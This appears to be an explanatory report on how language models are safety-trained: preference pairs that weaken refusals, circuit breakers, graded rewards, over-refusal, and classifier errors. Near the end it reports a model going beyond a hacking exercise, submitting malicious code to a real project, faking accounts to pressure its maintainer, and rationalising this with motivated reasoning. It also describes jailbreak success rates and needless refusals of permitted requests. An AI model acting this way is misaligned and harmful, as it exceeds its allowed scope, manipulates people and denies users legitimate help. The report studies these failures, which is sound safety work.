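Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected reply down. The push is strong while the model still ranks the rejected reply higher, and it weakens as the ranking improves. It acts on every token of the rejected reply, including those deep inside a harmful answer, which supervised training on a short refusal does not directly affect.

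However, the loss depends only on how much the probability of one reply changes relative to the other's. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of 0.6 and a harmful answer with 0.2, and training lowers them to 0.4 and 0.01. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57, although the refusal has become a third less likely. The combined probability of all other replies rises from 0.2 to 0.59, and the loss is the same whichever of them became more likely. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic works the same way.

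### Two safe replies can weaken refusal

Pairs of safe replies, such as a clear refusal preferred to a clumsy one, would keep forbidden text out of the dataset, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that training on such pairs can make a model comply with harmful requests.

The researchers call the underlying problem likelihood displacement. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected replies, but the preferred reply becomes less likely and other replies become more likely. They demonstrated this on a task where a model gives a one-word answer on whether it agrees with a statement. After some supervised fine-tuning on the preferred words, they trained the model with DPO on a single statement, with one word preferred to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs with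 different statements.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the displaced probability went to other spellings of "yes", which was harmless. When the preferred and rejected words were similar in meaning, much of the displaced probability went to words that meant the opposite.

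The explanation lies in how a model chooses a word. It compares its hidden state with a vector W for each word in its vocabulary. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so any other word z gains in proportion to

W_z · (W₊ − W₋),

apart from a term that is the same for every word. To simplify, suppose each vector were a single number for agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for both "No" and "Nope", and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. "Yes" then gains and "Nope" loses, although "Nope" means the same as the preferred word. Real vectors have many more dimensions, but the subtraction still removes much of what the two words share, which here is the negation. Nothing in the data holds "Yes" down either. As *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference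 Optimization* (2025) points out, a reply that appears in no pair gets no preference signal of its own.

Razin and colleagues then tested preference training on refusals. They took versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B that already had some safety training and had each model write two replies to each harmful request. They always ranked a refusal above an answer, and used a reward model to choose when both replies were of the same kind. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals.

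DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops were similar on held-out requests. The data contained no harmless requests that could have taught the models to answer more, and an answer was never preferred to a refusal. The refusal rate still fell when the team trained only on pairs in which both responses were refusals.

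Wang and colleagues showed that training on helpful answers to harmless requests can weaken a model's refusals. Training on preference pairs in which both replies are refusals can have the same effect, even though the developer would be happy with either reply.

### Better pairs or a better loss

Razin and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing pairs whose replies had hidden states that were too similar. They summed the hidden states over each reply's tokens to get a vector s⁺ for the preferred reply and s⁻ for the rejected one. The similarity score is s⁺ · s⁻ − ‖s⁺‖², which they adjusted for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the drop returned when they kept more. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred reply also prevented the drop, though it left refusal rates lower than filtering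 did.

This remedy is of little use to a developer who wants to avoid forbidden text. The filter mostly discards pairs of refusals and keeps pairs with low scores, which tend to contain one refusal and one answer that complies.

Pairs without a clear safety contrast are also common outside the laboratory. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between medical answers with clinicians' safety ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of the votes, the preferred answer was rated no more harmless than the rejected one, although it was rated less harmless in only 4.0%. Two equally safe answers can still differ widely in other ways, so not every such pair will cause displacement. But a developer can't assume that general preference data teaches a safety boundary.

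Newer losses reduce displacement but don't eliminate it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the penalty meant to keep the model close to its original version. In theory this penalty covers every possible reply, but they proved that the same DPO loss also fits a weaker penalty covering only the replies in the dataset. Under the weaker penalty and a mild assumption about rewards, the best model gives every reply in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability.

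Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β for each reply by the ratio of the reply's current probability to its original probability, π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x). If a preferred reply becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which should pull it back towards its original probability. They trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. After four passes, a judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO.

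Preferred replies still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by a smaller amount. Pipano and colleagues proved that their condition on the loss is necessary for preventing displacement, but didn't prove that it is sufficient. They also didn't test refusals, where a small shift towards a third reply can matter much more than in a summary.

### Permitted replies that clearly differ

Displacement comes from similarity between the preferred and rejected answers, so two permitted replies should make a better pair if they do opposite things. For example, a helpful answer to a harmless request can be preferred to a needless refusal. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used 10,000 pairs of this kind and 10,000 in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer. They applied DPO to models that had already undergone supervised training on a mixture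 of refusals and helpful answers. The table shows refusal rates before and after DPO for the four models they measured directly.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

The pairs noticeably reduced over-refusal in the two Qwen models, but those models also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. The pairs had the opposite effect in Llama. Each result comes from a single run, and DPO can be fragile. In another version of the experiment, where the harmless pairs contained two helpful answers, Llama refused 29.5% of harmless requests in one run and 74.8% in another run with the data file in a different order.

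Even here, the rejected replies in the harmful half of the data were harmful answers. They seem hard to replace, because the natural permitted replies to a harmful request are refusals and safe redirections, which may be too similar to each other to make good pairs.

### The case for showing wrong answers

The best evidence that wrong answers teach something extra comes from school science. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, wanted to vary the number of right and wrong answers independently, which DPO doesn't allow because its examples come in pairs. They therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model (in practice, two small add-ons to one model). One learned to reproduce correct answers and the other learned to reproduce incorrect ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system picks the option with the highest value of

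log p₊(answer | question) − log p₋(answer | question),

where p₊ comes from the copy trained on correct answers and p₋ from the copy trained on incorrect ones. An option scores well if the first copy finds it likely and the second does not.

Mistral 7B answered 60% of the test questions correctly before training and 66% after training on 6,615 correct answers. Adding a second copy, trained on wrong answers, raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the gain came early, with the increase from 64 to 128 wrong answers adding nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average. The system did almost as well when the first copy had no fine-tuning.

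The model learned the most from plausible wrong answers. When asked which substance is a compound, for example, "salt water" was a more useful wrong answer than a phrase taken from another question. Training on correct answers hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones, and the second copy made up for this. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much new science, so these answers must help the model use knowledge it already has.

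Another possible explanation is that the second copy partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options, since the wrong options in the training and test questions come from the same benchmark. This can't explain the whole gain, because even using completely unrelated text as the wrong answer raised accuracy to about 70%. This smaller gain is interesting for safety training because unrelated text is easy to find and contains nothing forbidden, but the experiment only covered factual questions with fixed options, and the combined system can't easily write its own replies. Applying the same design directly to safety would also require training a model to produce forbidden answers, which fails even the weakest version of the goal.

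*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), by contrast, argues that the quality of the preferred replies limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the two replies differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little. If that holds for safety, a developer who uses harmful replies as rejected answers may not need the most dangerous ones.

In safety experiments, preference training with harmful rejected answers has produced large gains. In *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025), it reduced an Alpaca model's average harmful-response rate from 37.14% to 7.63%. The paper doesn't compare this with training on the preferred refusals alone, so the result doesn't show how much the harmful answers contributed.

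Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained three models on 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. The average success rate of one jailbreak fell from 41.1% to 2.7%, while over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%. In a separate test on the smallest model, pairs filtered to have one safe and one unsafe reply worked better than unfiltered pairs, as the findings on displacement would predict. But after the models were then trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions, the jailbreak succeeded 43.6% of the time.

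A developer who is willing to train on harmful replies can still use fewer of them. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, represented each preference pair by the difference between the hidden states of its two replies and picked pairs whose differences pointed in varied directions. Training on 30,000 of 259,000 pairs, or 11.6%, recovered most of the safety gain from training on all of them. The developer would still have to store and protect a large collection of rejected replies.

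### Why circuit breakers need harmful text

Some methods train a model's hidden states instead of its choice of words. The best known comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It uses one set of harmful texts and another set to preserve, which includes ordinary conversations and refusals. If h is the hidden state of the original model and h′ that of the model in training, the loss is roughly

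c₁ · max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h′ − h‖ on text to preserve.

The first term makes the new hidden states perpendicular to the old ones whenever the model processes harmful content, and the second keeps everything else as it was. Training starts with most of the weight on the first term and gradually shifts it to the second. Afterwards, a model that begins a harmful answer loses the internal state it needs to continue. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes the effect as a short circuit in the model's output.

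The method needs harmful text because a hidden state exists only while the model processes particular text. To change the model's state halfway through a harmful answer, the developer must run half a harmful answer through it, since the request alone gives only the state before the answer starts. The model never learns to write the harmful text, so the method satisfies "never a target", but the dataset must contain that text. The dataset's composition also influences which harmful inputs trigger the breaker, so a developer who left out the most dangerous category to avoid storing it might get the weakest protection there.

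Using harmful text doesn't guarantee good results. Guan and colleagues gave three steering methods the same unsafe replies that DPO used. The best of the three lowered the success rate of the same jailbreak only from 41.1% to 30.8%, and the other two barely changed it.

### Comparisons with methods that do without it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals and harmless conversations, which uses no harmful replies. Their method, also called HARC, builds on Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal as separate directions. It trains the model to activate the two directions together, both while reading the request and while writing the reply. In the table, "attacks" is the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless XSTest requests refused.

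| Training | Harmful replies used? | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks / over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 43.0% / 10.9% | 63.2% / 9.1% |
| Supervised, refusals and harmless conversations | No | 15.7% / 23.9% | 25.7% / 33.9% |
| DPO | Yes | 6.7% / 48.8% | 32.4% / 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | Yes | 12.0% / 11.3% | 50.9% / 5.7% |
| HARC | Yes | 9.2% / 3.5% | 13.3% / 2.6% |

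On Qwen, supervised training without harmful replies stopped more attacks than either DPO or circuit breakers, but it also led the model to refuse twice as many harmless requests as DPO did. On Llama, it stopped fewer attacks than DPO but led to half as many refusals of harmless requests.

Much of the weakness of supervised training comes from one attack, which disguises the request as code to complete. Supervised training made both models more vulnerable to this attack. Across the other three attacks, the average success rate on Llama was 5.8% after supervised training and 3.7% after DPO. On Qwen, it was 17.4% after supervised training and 30.0% after DPO. The DPO models were trained on a different dataset, so the differences don't come only from the rejected replies.

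A comparison among reasoning models favours preference training more clearly. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) extends DPO from pairs to ranked lists and scores the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave unsafe answers 1.1% of the time and unsafe reasoning 7.0% of the time, compared with 10.7% and 29.0% after training on STAR-1's safe replies. The two methods again differ in more than their use of unsafe examples, so a fair test would keep the requests and preferred replies the same and add or remove only the rejected replies.

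HARC has the best balance of the two error rates in the table, and it may depend less on harmful replies than it appears to there. The full method needs them to find the directions for harm and refusal in the model's own writing. Chua and colleagues also tried a version that acts only on the hidden states of the request. This version needs harmful and harmless requests, refusals and ordinary answers, but no harmful answers, which the contrastive refinement in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* doesn't need either. On average it resisted attacks about as well as the full method, but it over-refused more.

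## Grading the model's own answers against a written rule

Unlike preference pairs, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write a harmful answer in advance, because the developer can supply just requests and a rule. The model never learns to imitate the violations that the grader catches, but it does have to produce some violations during training.

### Why the model has to break the rule

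For each request x, the model usually writes a group of answers y₁, …, yₙ, which the grader scores r₁, …, rₙ. A common form of training moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ | x),

where r̄ is the group's average score. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the others become less likely. If all the scores are equal, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

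With a grader that only passes or fails answers, the model learns only from requests on which it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team had Qwen3-4B write eight answers to each of a set of harmful requests, then dropped every request whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. About 20,400 examples remained, so the model had written at least that many unsafe answers before reinforcement learning began.

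Deleting these answers after scoring keeps them out of the dataset, but the method remains unsuitable for material that is illegal even to create.

Razin and colleagues found that preference training moved probability to replies that appeared in no training pair. Sampling the model's own answers helps with this displacement. If a harmful reply becomes more likely during reinforcement learning, the model will eventually write it and the grader can mark it down.

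### Safety scores need a counterweight

A grader that checks only safety teaches the model to refuse. The Qwen team trained one copy of its model with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for anything else. It trained another copy with a hybrid reward, in which a separate model scored helpfulness but scores were capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The table shows results without a separate reasoning step. Two outside models judged safety, because a model can learn to exploit the grader that trains it.

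| Training reward | Safe answers (Qwen3-235B as judge) | Safe answers (WildGuard as judge) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

OpenAI had worked on the same problem for GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. A grader estimated the probability φᵢ that each statement was true, and the total reward was

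R = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ.

The team labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and over-refusal 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. The data for fitting the weights wᵢ included a violating reply to each request that the model should refuse.

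Researchers still use additive rewards of this kind. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe reply to a sensitive but permitted request earns 0.5 points, and answering the request earns another 1.0. A needless refusal counts as safe, so it gets a third of the available points.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that starts with the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three response modes instead of a choice between answering and refusing:

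- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it outright;
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model is declining and offers alternatives, when it can't safely help with any part of the request.

In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean a borderline or minor one. The other gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is

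r = h × s.

Suppose a user asks for the exact specifications of a circuit that sets off fireworks remotely. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | h | s | r | r minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| Advice on standards and certified equipment, with a circuit model that leaves out the numbers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | +0.37 |

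Training makes both the full answer and the bare refusal less likely, although the refusal breaks no rule. An answer with s = 0 always gets zero reward here, whereas with an additive reward, a very helpful violation could still score highest if the safety weights were too small.

The formula can still reward minor violations. Suppose a fourth answer adds one detail that the policy forbids, which raises h to 0.8 and lowers s to 0.8. Its reward is 0.64, higher than the fully safe answer's. Extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises h by a larger factor than it lowers s. The formula therefore guarantees that forbidden text is "never a target" only when the safety model scores a violation at or near zero. A steeper penalty for small violations would reduce the problem.

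The reward models also miss forbidden text in the model's reasoning, because they score only the final answer. If the model works out the forbidden numbers in its reasoning and then writes a safe answer, training can reinforce the reasoning along with the answer. The Qwen team's reward also covers the reasoning. Developers who leave the reasoning untrained so they can monitor it can't assume it is free of forbidden text.

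### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They kept the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data the same. They tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent and rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. "Dual-use" prompts are those whose intent is unclear and that ask for information that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

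| Apparent intent | Safety, compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | Similar overall, slightly worse for illegal activity | Gain of more than 1 point |

The safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the refusal model's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the refusal model and scored about 0.5 points higher on helpfulness.

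The large gain on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks. The helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3. Replacing "I can't help with that" with a polite redirection gains a point or two, and the training reward encourages this. The better safety on dual-use requests matters more, because refusal training is weakest there.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the grader. On prompts about illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from using a grader that scores answers the way the training reward does.

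### From the request to the answer

The fireworks example comes from OpenAI's tests of o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse. o3 gave the full specifications when the request was worded like a technical exercise, but refused when the user began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same information. Its response depended on what the user seemed to want, which the user could change by rewording the request. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the request sounded innocent, and offered safer help.

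OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be permitted. A user who hides that intent gets only the high-level answer that anyone could get.

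In the earlier chemical example, a grader can teach the model how much detail to give, which refusals teach poorly. Much like Gold's informant, the grader can mark a level 5 answer as acceptable and a level 6 answer as a violation, and no one has to write either answer in advance.

This also affects over-refusal. Reflection's 2026 recipe still scores each reply according to the label on the request. The judge is given the underlying aim of a jailbreak and, for agents, the unsafe action, which should make its verdicts more accurate. But if someone mislabels a harmless request as harmful, the reward teaches the model not to answer it. With r = h × s, a bare refusal scores lower than any safe answer that is more helpful, whatever the label. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also reports that training models to reason about whether a request is malicious only partly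 reduces over-refusal.

Some of the burden shifts to legitimate users, who get an incomplete answer instead of a refusal. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs the numbers doesn't get them from GPT-5. The over-refusal rate doesn't capture this, because the policy now forbids giving those numbers to anyone. Yuan and colleagues report average helpfulness, which would reflect partial answers. It rose slightly for benign requests, but the average could still hide losses for a small group of experts.

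### How the grader learns the line

A grader can judge whether an answer crosses a boundary using a policy that it reads each time, labelled examples, or a list of warning signs. OpenAI and Anthropic built the systems below to classify or screen content, but the same kinds of grader can score answers during training, as Qwen3Guard does.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to be judged, reasons about them, and returns a label. A developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy, without supplying a forbidden example. OpenAI recommends the model for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where label quality matters more than speed.

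Anthropic's method puts the rule into the classifier's training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals but keeps the violations. The team also translates and rewords the examples and adds jailbreaks, then trains one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. This method deliberately produces a lot of forbidden text. The assistant isn't trained on this text, but somebody has to store and protect the classifier's dataset.

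Some of the knowledge needed to recognize worrying conversations about nuclear weapons is classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year testing Claude models for nuclear risks. It then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish these conversations from ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. The agency could therefore explain what to flag without revealing the secrets behind the list. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether building the classifier also required harmful answers.

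The next table gives the published results, including those in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of Anthropic's system. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are violations and the share of violations that the grader flags.

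| Grader | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Texts labelled correctly under every one of several policies | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and on ToxicChat | 82.9% and 79.3% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, improved (chemical weapons) | New jailbreak attempts blocked | Over 95%, compared with 14% unguarded |
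| Constitutional Classifiers, improved (chemical weapons) | Increase in refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear classifier | Worrying test prompts detected | 94.8% |
| Nuclear classifier | Harmless test prompts flagged | None |

The tests are too different to rank the graders. The 46.3% score looks low because one mistake under any policy makes the whole text count as wrong. If there were five policies and the grader's errors were independent, a grader that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, so the easiest grader to build without forbidden text is not always the most accurate.

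Much of Anthropic's progress was in reducing false alarms. The drop from 44% to 0.38 points overstates that progress, because the improved classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of dangers, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Their changes included a much longer list of permitted categories, which gives the classifier more examples of harmless content.

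The nuclear classifier's clean record on harmless prompts rests on a small sample. If its only errors were misses, its overall accuracy of 96.2% and detection rate of 94.8% imply that about 73% of the roughly 300 test prompts were worrying, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could plausibly make no errors on a sample that small. After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

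### When the grader is wrong

If the grader is too strict, training penalizes permitted answers and the model over-refuses. Mu and colleagues saw this when they used graders of different sizes. The smallest judged the yes-or-no statements correctly 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. Safety stayed about the same, but models trained with smaller graders over-refused more.

A grader that is too lenient rewards forbidden text and so trains the model to produce it. When a grader filters data for supervised fine-tuning, a 2% error rate lets through a limited number of bad examples. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and moves towards whatever scores well, so a rare error can become common. Suppose the policy permits answers up to level 5, but the grader also accepts level 6. If users find level 6 answers more helpful, those answers earn the highest reward,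 and the model learns to give them even though the policy forbids them. A model that refuses anything suspicious is less exposed to this error because it stays further from the limit.

Reasonable policies often differ on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for such cases, which a developer can count as safe or unsafe. Counting them as unsafe gives the 4-billion-parameter version an F1 score of 90.8% on one set of prompts (Aegis) and 69.5% on another (ToxicChat). Counting them as safe gives the same classifier 76.3% on Aegis and 82.8% on ToxicChat. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf classifier therefore also adopts somebody else's policy.

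The two judges of the Qwen team's hybrid model also disagreed. One rated 1.9% of its answers unsafe, and the other 13.5%. They nearly agreed about the model trained only for safety, but that model refused almost everything. Using a second grader can reveal such disagreements, but people still have to read some of the disputed answers to decide which grader is right. If the grader uses a written policy, the developer may be able to fix the error by rewriting a sentence. Correcting a trained classifier usually requires producing new examples on both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe.

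## Whether the boundary holds in new situations

Training examples cover only a small part of what users will ask a model and what the model will do. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in the training data. A boundary can fail in such a situation, for example when a harmful request comes in new wording or another language, when it concerns a topic that training left out, when the model is working with tools instead of chatting, or when somebody has trained the model further on an unrelated task. A model that keeps to the boundary in one of these situations can cross it in another, so developers have to test each one separately.

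### New wording and new languages

Safety training usually protects better against direct harmful requests than against disguised ones. In the *Self-ReSET* experiments, for example, two reasoning models trained on STAR-1's safe replies handled direct requests much better than jailbreaks. But the two test sets differ in more than wording. Before safety training, one of the models did better on the jailbreaks than on the direct requests.

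Measuring a model's hidden states helps explain what the model reacts to. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted probes, simple classifiers that read these states, to finished chat models. They read the states at the end of the request, which Zhao and colleagues had linked to harm, and at the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues had linked to the coming refusal. Both probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests came from the same sources as those used for fitting.

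The researchers then tried harmful requests from other sources, along with harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. The ranges below are across models.

| Probe position | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| End of the prompt | 97–99% | 47–83% |

The signal closest to the refusal decision detected nearly every harmful request from the new sources, but it also flagged about half or more of the harmless look-alikes. The harm signal rarely flagged the look-alikes, but at a threshold set on familiar requests it missed about half or more of the new harmful ones. A high refusal rate on newly worded harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the boundary, because the model may be reacting to alarming words, which only a test with harmless look-alikes would reveal.

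Cao and colleagues worked only in English. A developer can translate the training requests into other languages, as Anthropic did for its classifiers, but tests in those languages then can't measure whether the boundary carries over without training in them.

### New topics

Refusals taught on one topic carry over only partly to others. López-Ávila and colleagues taught a model to refuse political requests, but this made it only slightly safer on other subjects once it had also learned to answer harmless requests. Good conduct may carry over more easily. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about well-behaved AI systems also improved choices in situations the documents did not cover.

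Progress can also be uneven across topics in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in longer conversations, the model handled biological weapons better than the earlier Opus 5 but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. On single requests it was slightly less safe than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. These results show that a developer can't use improvement on one dangerous subject as evidence about the rest. They don't test unseen topics, because Anthropic probably covers all these subjects in training.

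### From chat to tools

A model that uses tools takes many steps, reads results that nobody wrote for it, and can cause harm that no user asked for. One such failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

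The test conditions made such behavior easier than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and run the model without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Cyber Daily reported that a configuration error had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which led the models to try more transgressive approaches. AISI had also not explicitly told the models not to manipulate people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The test therefore unintentionally measured whether the boundary held without being stated.

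Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the failure for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and used a simulator to supply the results of its actions. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue its task in some replays and asked it about the attack in others.

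Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person when given about four clarifications, but it still continued the attack in all 25 replays when given all 16. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 replays.

Those three failures are worrying, but the other 22 replays matter more for how to teach a boundary. A plain prohibition usually stopped the model, but facts from which it could have inferred the prohibition never did. The model evidently had the relevant ethical knowledge, since it could answer correctly when asked, but it didn't apply that knowledge in the middle of a long task.

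The model often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was a staged target, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning. They hypothesize that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

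Anthropic took a similar view of the conduct, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports that when the company replayed the attack from its middle or later stages, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time. When researchers added evidence that the targets were real, it stopped 5% of the time. In similar incidents, Anthropic had already found biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

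### Newer models on the same kind of test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason, taken from each model's reasoning, for not carrying out the attack.

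| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
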